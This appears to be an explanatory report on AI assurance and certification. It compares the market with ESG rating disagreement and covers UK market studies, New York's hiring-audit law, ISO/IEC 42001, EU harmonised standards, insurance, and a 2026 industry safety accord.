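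Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement on average, scope for 38 per cent and weight for only 6 per cent. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. But agreeing on weights would have brought the agencies' ratings only slightly closer.

Agencies even differed over facts that anyone can look up. Their scores for whether the same person serves as chair and chief executive had a correlation of just 0.59. Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions on lobbying.

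Some of the disagreement reflected a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This effect explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general impression of it. Another is that some agencies mark a company down on every question it leaves unanswered, regardless of its conduct.

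The 56 per cent share for measurement depends partly on how Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had none in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as differences in scope. The share rose to 60 per cent when they used SASB's broader categories, and scope mattered as much as measurement under a different statistical method. The safest finding is that weight mattered little, because it held in every version. The data are also old, although the 2017 ratings gave similar results.

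### One company, two raters

An invented clothing company shows how the split works. The scores are points above or below the average company.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | +20 | 40% | −20 | 70% |
| Water use | +10 | 40% | +10 | 30% |
| Lobbying | +30 | 20% | Not covered | None |
| **Overall rating** | **+18** | | **−11** | |

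Rater A rates the company well above average and Rater B rates it below average, a gap of 29 points. Of these, 6 points (30 × 20 per cent) come from a difference in scope, because only Rater A covers lobbying.

Giving both raters the same weights for the categories they share isolates the effect of measurement. The midpoints of their weights are 55 per cent for labour and 35 per cent for water. The raters agree about water but are 40 points apart on labour, so measurement accounts for 40 × 55 per cent, or 22 points. The remaining point of the gap comes from the difference in weights. Berg and colleagues estimate the common weights statistically, but the logic is the same.

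Rater A scored labour practices by staff turnover, which is low, and Rater B by lawsuits from workers, which are frequent. Neither rater is wrong, since workers may stay because there are no other jobs in town and sue because conditions are bad. An investor who sees only the scores of +18 and −11 would not learn this. A committee that got both raters to agree on weights would narrow the gap by one point.

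### More disclosure, more disagreement

Berg and colleagues recommend better reporting by companies as a remedy for disagreement between rating agencies, but Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Disagreement also grew after governments made disclosure compulsory, so it is less likely that the pattern arose because controversial companies chose to disclose more. Agencies disagreed more about results, such as emissions, than about policies.

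More disclosure may lead to more disagreement because it gives agencies more to interpret. They may all give a similar low default score to a company that reports nothing, but when a company publishes fifty figures, each agency has to decide which ones matter and what counts as good. However, the study covers years before the ISSB's standards existed, when companies chose many of their own measures. The new standards may do better if every company reports the same figures, but the low agreement over who chairs the board suggests that clean data will remove only part of the problem.

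Regulators could also make the agencies use one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and remove the incentive to improve it. A later piece by Berg, also titled *Aggregate Confusion* (2025), adds that credit raters all try to predict one measurable event, failure to repay, while ESG raters have no such outcome to predict. Berg would standardise what companies disclose and leave its interpretation open.

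The EU has taken roughly this approach. Its regulation on ESG rating agencies has applied since 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises them. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, existing agencies had until 2 November 2026 to apply or stop offering ratings in the EU, and small agencies get lighter rules for three years. When the European Commission proposed the law, it said that agencies would keep full control of their methods.

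Agencies must instead explain those methods. Eurosif's *ESG Ratings* lists the separate environmental, social and governance components and their weights among the required disclosures. Detailed rules published in July 2026 also require agencies to keep ratings separate from their other business, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026).

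Publishing the weights behind a rating is useful but addresses the smallest source of disagreement between agencies. Publishing how an agency measures labour practices would help much more, if investors read it. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators also require agencies to map their data to shared categories. An investor could then replace one agency's weak water score with a better one from a rival, and agencies would have to compete on the quality of each measurement.

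### Did rivalry prepare the merger or delay it?

The IFRS Foundation (2021) acknowledged both sides of this argument when it announced the ISSB, saying that voluntary frameworks had prompted innovation and that fragmentation had raised costs. Defenders of the rival bodies can point to how quickly the ISSB worked. A joint group produced its first drafts in six months because it could combine the TCFD's approach to climate risk with SASB's industry metrics and material from the CDSB. A committee starting from nothing would have needed far longer, and might not have thought of separate metrics for each industry.

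Critics can point out that GRI published its first guidelines in 2000 and the ISSB published its first standards in 2023. In the years between, investors had figures they couldn't easily compare, and companies paid staff to answer similar questions several times.

Both accounts are partly right, but rivalry doesn't explain the whole delay. In 2000 few large investors wanted ESG data, and accounting bodies had shown little interest in setting the rules. By 2020 more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion in total, had committed to using ESG information. Berg and colleagues note that financial reporting also took about a century to converge. The harm from rivalry is easier to see after about 2015, when the main approaches existed and investors wanted comparable figures, but the bodies still published separately. This suggests that rivalry caused a delay of perhaps five years, although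 nobody can observe what a single body would have done.

The disclosure bodies were also mostly non-profits, and none of them lost shareholders' money by giving its text to the ISSB. The commercial rating agencies, by contrast, kept separate methods even after large financial firms bought several of them. MSCI acquired KLD in 2010, but KLD's ratings and MSCI's own continued to differ, mostly because they covered different topics. In this respect, the owners of private AI frameworks resemble the rating agencies more than the CDSB.

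### How far the comparison with AI goes

Matus and Veale (2022) argue in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning* that people who design AI certificates should learn more from sustainability schemes than from networking standards. Router makers have to follow the networking standard because their routers can't connect to other devices otherwise. But a hiring tool can still sort applications if it ignores a fairness standard, so its maker needs another reason to comply, such as a law or a demanding customer, as timber and coffee producers did.

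AI and sustainability also share what economists call credence properties, which a buyer can't check even after using the product. Someone who drinks a coffee can't tell from the taste how much the picker earned, and a company that uses an AI model can't see how the developer collected the training data or how much carbon the training emitted.

Matus and Veale find another similarity in supply chains. One firm may train a model, another may pay workers abroad to label data, and a third may build the product customers buy. A certificate for the finished product may give little information about the earlier stages. The Omnibus package required the Commission to allow for the difficulty companies have getting information from suppliers, especially in emerging markets. AI certifiers are likely to have the same difficulty with model developers, who often keep their training data secret.

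AI suppliers usually pay their own assessors, which in one respect puts AI certification in a worse starting position than ESG ratings. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so a company can't shop for a lenient rater, and the raters at least disagree honestly. Suppose six assessors scored AI products with an average correlation of 0.54, like the ESG raters, and each supplier published only its best score. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average product would typically look 0.86 standard deviations better than it was, enough to rank it above about 80 per cent of products scored by a single assessor. If the assessors agreed as closely as credit raters do, the gain would be only about 0.13 standard deviations.

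One large advantage AI has over ESG is that assessors can test many products directly. They can give a hiring tool the same thousand applications twice, changing only the applicants' sex, and count the differences in the results. An ESG rater can't make a mining company repeat last year under controlled conditions. When two AI assessors disagree, each can run the other's test on the same version of the product. *Certification of Machine Learning Applications in the Context of Trustworthy AI* argues for certification that includes this kind of testing of a system's components. Testing could remove much of the disagreement that comes from measurement, but it can't settle which definition of fairness to use, and it reveals little about where the training data came from.

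AI also changes much faster than a factory does. A rating of a company's water use may stay roughly right for a year, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. *AI Certification* therefore recommends criteria that will stay relevant, such as how an organisation governs its systems. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, calls for flexible schemes that are revised in light of their results and can remove a certifier that performs badly. It also warns against waiting for scandals to force changes, as they helped to do in sustainability certification.

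Criteria that stay valid from one model version to the next have the same limits as a management-system certificate, while test results go out of date with each new version. But repeating an automated test takes little effort, so a buyer can reasonably ask for new results whenever the supplier changes the model. By contrast, an investor who wants to know whether a mine has become safer usually has to wait for the next annual report.

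## What is known about the quality of AI assurance on sale today

A buyer who wants new test results needs a competent firm to run the tests, but has few ways to tell which firms are competent. The UK government has studied the firms that offer these checks, and New York City has made employers publish some of the results.

### Who sells AI assurance

An estimated 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Together they employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought to produce it.

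| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | 35% |
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 | 16% |
| Companies that use AI and assure it in-house | 33 | 6% |

These firms mainly sell two kinds of product: advice, training and procedures that help a client organise its own checks, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. Larger providers tend to offer audits of a system's whole life cycle, while smaller ones more often review a client's governance at arm's length. A firm can therefore sell assurance without testing any AI system.

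The largest group of suppliers also builds AI. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see how their models were made, while outside assessors struggle to get that information. But developers also have a commercial interest in a good result. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. There were only 35 participants, but their worry is reasonable. The specialists, whose independence is more credible, account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion.

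The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 firms in its foreword, but its introduction refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and credits that number to the same 2024 research. Neither document explains the difference. No combination of the four groups in the table adds up to 161, so the smaller count can't be the result of leaving out a whole group, such as the developers. Most likely, 524 firms sell in the UK and 161 of them are based there. The figures of £1.01 billion and 12,500 jobs cover all 524 firms.

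### Why the forecast nearly tripled

DSIT's 2024 study projected that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, and the government's 2025 roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the calculations for DSIT, explains that the lower figure assumes the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many obstacles remain. The higher figure assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed, which would give companies more AI to check.

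Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast requires growth of about 18 per cent a year and the higher one about 30 per cent. The government has not reconciled the two in either document, and it made the difference unclear from the start. In the 2024 foreword, the minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although the consultants expected it to get there without much action. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, give the date for the higher figure as 2030 instead of the roadmap's 2035, which would require growth of more than 60 per cent a year.

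Neither forecast says anything about quality. If the argument about certification shopping is right, a market could reach £18.8 billion by selling easy passes.

### What buyers can't see

The UK government describes the quality of the AI assurance goods and services on sale as "currently unclear". It found certificates of competence in AI assurance but could not easily establish how good they were. None came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that vets certifiers and testers. The technical standards that might define good work were also still in development.

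The government found that neither buyers nor officials had a dependable way to tell good assurance firms from the rest. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, bad cars drive out good ones under this same condition. But the government did not test a sample of assurance firms and find them poor, so "unclear" does not mean bad.

Buyers seem poorly placed to judge the quality of assurance themselves. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, 98 per cent knew of risk assessments and 94 per cent knew of performance testing, but only 62 per cent knew of bias audits and 35 per cent of red teaming. Most users of assurance were trying to protect their reputation. Such buyers may be satisfied with a respectable certificate, whatever the quality of the work behind it. Members of the public likewise told DSIT that they looked for familiar brands and quality marks and did not always want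 the details. These shortcuts save time when someone has checked the assurance provider, but AI assurance providers often go unchecked.

Assessors train their staff in-house because few useful courses exist, and clients often refuse to share training data or other details of their systems. A capable assessor who sees only a client's documents may produce a weaker report than a mediocre assessor with full access to the model. A buyer comparing two reports therefore needs to know what each assessor was allowed to examine.

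### Certify the people, the process or the firm

The government considered three ways to improve quality.

Certifying professionals would require individual assessors to pass an examination or join a register, as accountants do. The public would know that a qualified person had done the work, but the qualification needs courses, examiners and an agreed list of skills, most of which do not exist yet.

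Certifying processes would attach a quality mark to a method, such as a bias audit. Two firms using the certified method should work in much the same way. BSI already bases its testing of algorithms and datasets on technical standards, including an ISO/IEC document on measuring bias. However, many assurance jobs combine several methods to suit one client, and certification would fix a method while good practice is still changing. The government also feared that certification might give the false impression that experts agreed.

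UKAS would accredit assurance firms. This is the most familiar of the three approaches, but UKAS needs requirements to assess firms against, and a single set would be hard to write because the firms do such different work.

The government began with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It did not think the profession was ready for a regulator either, so its first steps were a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs. It suggested starting with auditors, whose work is better established than other work in the field.

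This order makes sense if poor assurance comes mainly from a lack of skill. It helps less if the problem is that clients choose and pay their assessors. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to take a proper reading, but they became much more honest only when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. A code of ethics can require assessors to be independent, but a client who dislikes the verdict can still hire someone else next year.

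### A consortium with a year's homework

The government announced its plan for a consortium in September 2025 and launched it in June 2026. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from the chartered body for IT professionals that runs it, names UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute among the founding members. In its first year the consortium is to produce:

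- a framework of the skills assessors need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners
- a statement of the information assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on working with other countries' systems
- a plan for turning AI assurance into a recognised profession

By late 2026 the consortium had members, a chair and a division of labour, but it does not appear to have published any of these documents. Its first year runs to June 2027, so it is not late. techUK, the technology trade body that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, writes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that companies want assurance, but a profession able to deliver it credibly does not yet exist. Some of techUK's members sell assurance, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

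Measurement is at a similarly early stage. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, asked for evidence on AI testing to help its new Centre for AI Measurement decide which problems to tackle first. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test shows how a system performed on one set of data, but a buyer also needs to know how uncertain the result is and whether it would hold with different data, staff and routines. A skills framework will be of limited use if skilled assessors have no agreed way to answer those questions.

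### Are 38 per cent of AI governance tools faulty?

One statistic is repeatedly cited as evidence that AI assurance is poor. DSIT's 2024 study cited a finding that more than 38 per cent of the AI governance tools in one review contained problematic metrics. The 2025 roadmap restated this as "as much as 38% of AI governance tools" may use metrics that could cause harm, and offered it as evidence about assurance tools on the market. VentureBeat ran the blunter headline *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*.

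The figure comes from *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon's 2023 report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They looked at more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international organisations, and 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (38.9 per cent) had the fault.

| Publisher | Tool | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's public procurement agency | Terms for buying AI | LIME |
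| Inter-American Development Bank | Data science toolkit | Shapley values |
| India's NITI Aayog | Responsible AI principles | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Method for assessing fairness | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME |
| Singapore's media development authority | AI Verify software | AI Fairness 360, SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | Accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 |
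| OECD | Catalogue of tools | 15 entries using these methods |

SHAP and LIME are ways of explaining a model's output. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, such as an applicant's income and age. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. Critics say both can give tidy explanations that misrepresent what the model did. Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 are sets of fairness measures. Kaye and Dixon object that both tools draw on the four-fifths rule, a 0.8 threshold from US employment practice, in settings it was never meant for.

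A tool counted as faulty if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated any of these methods, a criterion that is easy to meet. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance an agency might consider. Kaye and Dixon object to one of its several techniques, whose documentation cites a research paper that used the 0.8 threshold. An official following the GAO's accountability framework might never come across that technique. Singapore's monetary authority had even warned, in a related document, that explanation techniques such as SHAP and LIME can introduce bias.

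None of the seven tools is a commercial vendor's product, so the 38 per cent figure is not direct evidence about proprietary frameworks. It is indirectly relevant because a company's method can acquire official standing without anybody checking that it suits the new use. IBM, for example, developed AI Fairness 360 before giving it to the Linux Foundation, and three government bodies then referred to it. The figure also can't be generalised to all public tools, because Kaye and Dixon did not choose their 18 at random. Even if they had, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent.

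Kaye and Dixon's broader finding is better supported and more useful. Only some publishers of governance tools check the tools' quality, and those that do may not follow any recognised standard. Kaye and Dixon want tools to come with documentation, testing and a way for users to report problems, as ordinary products do.

### What New York's employers published

Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to see what happens when a government creates demand for AI audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to post a summary of their yearly bias audit online and tell applicants about the tool.

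For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the results a few months later. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website, searching as a determined applicant might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 with both. Some employers using the same software had posted the same report, so there were 13 different reports.

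A missing audit is weak evidence that an employer broke the law, so we can't conclude that 95 per cent of employers did. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies can use the same software and only one of them need an audit, because the other says it gives the score less weight. An employer without a report might also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find on its website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

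The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. A poor score doesn't violate Local Law 144, but it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a large lawsuit can cost much more. Selective publication would be enough to produce the results that Wright and colleagues saw. Suppose auditors examine 200 tools and half score below 0.8. If employers publish every good result but only five of the 100 bad ones, the public will see 105 audits, of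 which 95 per cent show a score of at least 0.8. This is a form of certification shopping in which the client withholds a bad audit instead of hiring a second auditor.

### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central archive, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could see whether the audited tool had improved.

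Gerchick and colleagues judge the audits incomplete as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is a comfortable 0.9 times the men's. The tool also selects 10 of 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73.

The prescribed measure can also fail to reflect how an employer uses a tool. For software that scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 applicants might see 15 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.33 that the audit would not show.

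Auditors also have considerable freedom, even though the law sets a single formula. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it, and leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Two honest auditors could therefore choose different data and report different ratios. Employers usually rent these tools from vendors, so the auditor may never see the model or its training data.

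The city did little to make up for these gaps. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the state comptroller found far more potential violations than the city had, and also criticised how the city received complaints and kept records. The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. It is also one of three firms that together wrote more than half of the published audit reports, according to AI Audits USA.

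Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether hiring discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to see under the law, because employers decide both whether the law covers them and what the public gets to read.

### Who may certify against ISO/IEC 42001

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 has a more established system behind it, but in September 2025, almost two years after the standard came out, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the firms that certify against it. British companies could already get certificates, but not yet from a certifier that UKAS had fully accredited for this standard.

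Company announcements are a bad guide to how many organisations hold the certificate. Companies rarely announce that their certificate has lapsed, and they may not disclose whether the certifier was accredited. A useful count would come from ISO or the accreditors and include only valid, accredited certificates. Even that count would measure popularity, not quality, because a certificate can spread quickly by being good or by being easy to get.

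ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which forbids them to sell consultancy on the kind of system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know. An auditor with long experience of factory quality systems might not notice that a company had tested its model on the data used to train it.

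The new standard should make competence more consistent across certifiers. But clients can still choose and pay their own certifiers, and the standard doesn't apply to most of the market, since consultancies, bias auditors and sellers of testing software can operate without following it.

### Advising, certifying and writing the rules

Several organisations hold more than one of these roles. BSI takes part in the ISO and IEC work behind ISO/IEC 42001 and sells certification against that standard, as well as AIUC-1 audits and algorithm testing. It is also helping to write the skills framework for AI assessors as a member of the new consortium, and that framework will apply to its competitors. KPMG sells advice and assurance, and has agreed to help shape AIUC-1, the scheme under which one of its own AI agents was certified. In New York, auditors commented on the draft rules for Local Law 144,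 and some that sell the audits have since proposed changes to the rules.

This overlap is defensible because few people have audited an AI system, and rules written without them would probably be worse. BSI's experience may help the consortium avoid requirements that sound impressive but can't be carried out. The consortium also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that does not depend on selling audits.

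The risk depends on which roles a firm combines. A firm that helps write a standard and then certifies against it may favour rules that suit its existing services, such as a requirement for a qualification its staff already hold. Other members can object if they see the drafts. A firm that advises a client and then assesses that client is judging its own work, and outsiders may never find out. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses this second problem by banning accredited certifiers from consultancy, but the ban doesn't cover many sellers of AI assurance. Kaye and Dixon recommend that anyone who publishes governance tools identify and prevent conflicts of interest. A buyer can start by asking the assessor what else it has sold the supplier in the past two years.

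### The study that would settle it

The British research counted firms, the World Privacy Forum counted methods, and the New York studies counted documents. None of them measured whether AI systems that pass an assessment fail less often afterward than similar systems that don't.

An experiment could directly measure whether assessments reduce the number of wrong or harmful answers that AI agents give. A government or a large insurer could recruit companies that use AI agents to answer customers, and offer a free assessment to a randomly chosen half now and to the rest a year later. Before the first assessments and again afterwards, a separate team would ask every agent the same hidden questions and count the wrong or harmful answers, without knowing which agents had been assessed. The questions would have to differ from the assessors' own, or companies could improve their scores by preparing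 for the assessment.

Such a study need not be very large. Suppose the agents get 10 per cent of the hidden questions wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between agents. A study with about 100 agents in each group would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per cent. A comparison of insurance claims would need far more agents, because every agent receives a score but only a few lead to a claim. If only half of the companies took up the free assessment, the average effect would halve and the study would need about 400 agents in each group.

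Researchers could also assign the companies to different frameworks to see whether any framework reduces errors more than its rivals. Or they could let some companies choose their own assessor and give the others one at random, to see whether choosing the assessor weakens the check. Hidden questions would still miss rare disasters, so the researchers would also need to follow the companies for several years and record serious incidents.

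## How law, buyers and accreditation choose among frameworks

Nobody has run such a study, so lawmakers, large customers and insurers are choosing among frameworks without good evidence of which ones reduce harm. Their choices still shape the market, because suppliers will usually follow a standard that a court or an important customer recognises, even if it is mediocre and an excellent alternative exists.

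### Legal force for European standards

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. A harmonised standard acquires legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards on specific duties in the Act.
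2. A joint committee writes drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the duties it covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies. No private framework can offer this presumption, however good it is. ISO/IEC 42001 does not offer it either, because CEN's approval in March 2026 made it a European standard but not a harmonised one. CEN and CENELEC have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires.

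In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and its first major draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts with enough support at the comment stage could skip the final vote, and they hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the vote saves months but removes one of the chances to object that distinguish a formal standard from a private one.

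The delay also changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Act's high-risk duties should start only once the standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so that a slow committee can't hold up the law. But if the standards are late again, companies will have the duties without the presumption of conformity, unless the Commission writes substitute specifications.

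Harmonised standards remove much of the uncertainty about which text to follow, but they leave most of the checking to providers. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. A provider of biometric identification may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. A finished standard could therefore reduce outside checking.

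### A defence for companies that follow NIST

American states can reward companies for using the NIST framework, though they can't give it the status of a harmonised standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a legal defence if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework. Another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk can take the place of the NIST profile.

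A company must therefore both adopt the framework and find the problem through its own review. This condition is sensible because it rewards companies whose procedures work. The reward can be substantial, since a violation that a company can't fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

The defence may still have little effect on how companies behave. Texas mainly prohibits deliberate wrongdoing, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a company that carefully follows NIST's advice is unlikely to face that accusation. What counts as substantial compliance is also unclear. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company with a self-attestation like Akka's would still have to argue that it complied. The law doesn't define "recognized" either, so the owner of a popular private framework could argue that its text qualifies.

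Colorado's 2024 law is broader. Faveri and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive state law on private companies' use of AI. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As passed, it offered a defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and found and fixed their own violations. But the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 while a task force worked on changes, so a company should check the current text before relying on that defence.

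A legal defence gives suppliers a reason to adopt a framework even when customers can't tell how good it is. However, nobody tests whether a company followed the framework until something goes wrong and a regulator notices.

### What a few customers can demand

A few customers can determine which framework a supplier uses for everyone. Suppose, as before, that a strict assessment costs a supplier $60,000 and a lenient one $20,000. If each customer brings in $25,000 of profit, two who insist on the strict certificate are enough to justify the extra $40,000. The supplier's other 98 customers would have accepted either certificate, but they also get a more carefully checked product.

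Microsoft's supplier security and privacy programme accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence from companies that provide it with AI systems. A small software company that wants Microsoft's business therefore has a good reason to prefer that certificate to one for a consultancy's own framework, regardless of which framework it thinks is better.

Insurers can have a similar influence by refusing cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry, to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer uses the exclusion may need separate AI cover, and the seller of that cover can decide what evidence to accept. AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, while Armilla AI, which arranges AI insurance, carries out its own assessments. If both approaches become common,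 a supplier's choice of insurer could determine which framework it uses.

Expert customers and insurers partly solve the problem of hidden quality, but they choose schemes that protect themselves. A bank that buys a hiring tool wants to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and the applicants the tool rejects have no say in which certificate the bank requires. Large customers can also demand different certificates from the same supplier. If five of them do, the supplier pays for five assessments and the schemes' rules become no more alike.

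### Six companies hire their auditors

Governments can also ask for independent checking without specifying a framework. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in the two-page text:

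- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that confirms the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The companies later accepted some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company must hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January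 2027, and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The audits themselves have no completion deadline.

An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has finished writing the standards for its audit. The auditor could help by warning that a draft is too vague to test, but could also end up judging rules it helped to write. The board committee may hold its first review before the auditor has found anything. Because each company writes its own internal standards, the accord could produce six more proprietary frameworks. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which might bring their rules closer together, but all six would be agreeing on the rules for their own audits.

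The accord improves on a system in which companies mostly judged their own models. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by commissioning either a thorough investigation or a narrow review of paperwork.

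The small number of clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor that specialises in the largest AI models has six potential clients under the accord, so it could lose a sixth of its market by offending one of them. Auditors with plenty of other business would find it easier to deliver bad news, but they may know less about frontier models.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

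A licence is legal permission that an assessor must have to do a certain kind of work, whereas accreditation is often optional unless clients ask for it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web. Under the leaked bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators' reports would presumably be an important part of the evidence.

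Supporters of licensing can argue that it would keep out assessors who don't know how to test a model, and that the threat of losing a licence would make the rest more careful. An assessor who earns $300,000 a year would lose $1.5 million over five years without a licence, enough to offset the expected gain from passing an unsound firm in the earlier example. The threat works only if the authority withdraws licences from assessors who do bad work.

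Opponents of licensing can reply that nobody yet knows what the exam should contain. The UK consortium is still listing the skills an assessor needs, and an official who had to issue licences today might rely on years of experience or reputation. That would favour large audit firms over small groups of researchers who are better at breaking models. Fewer assessors would also mean fewer test methods and more shared blind spots.

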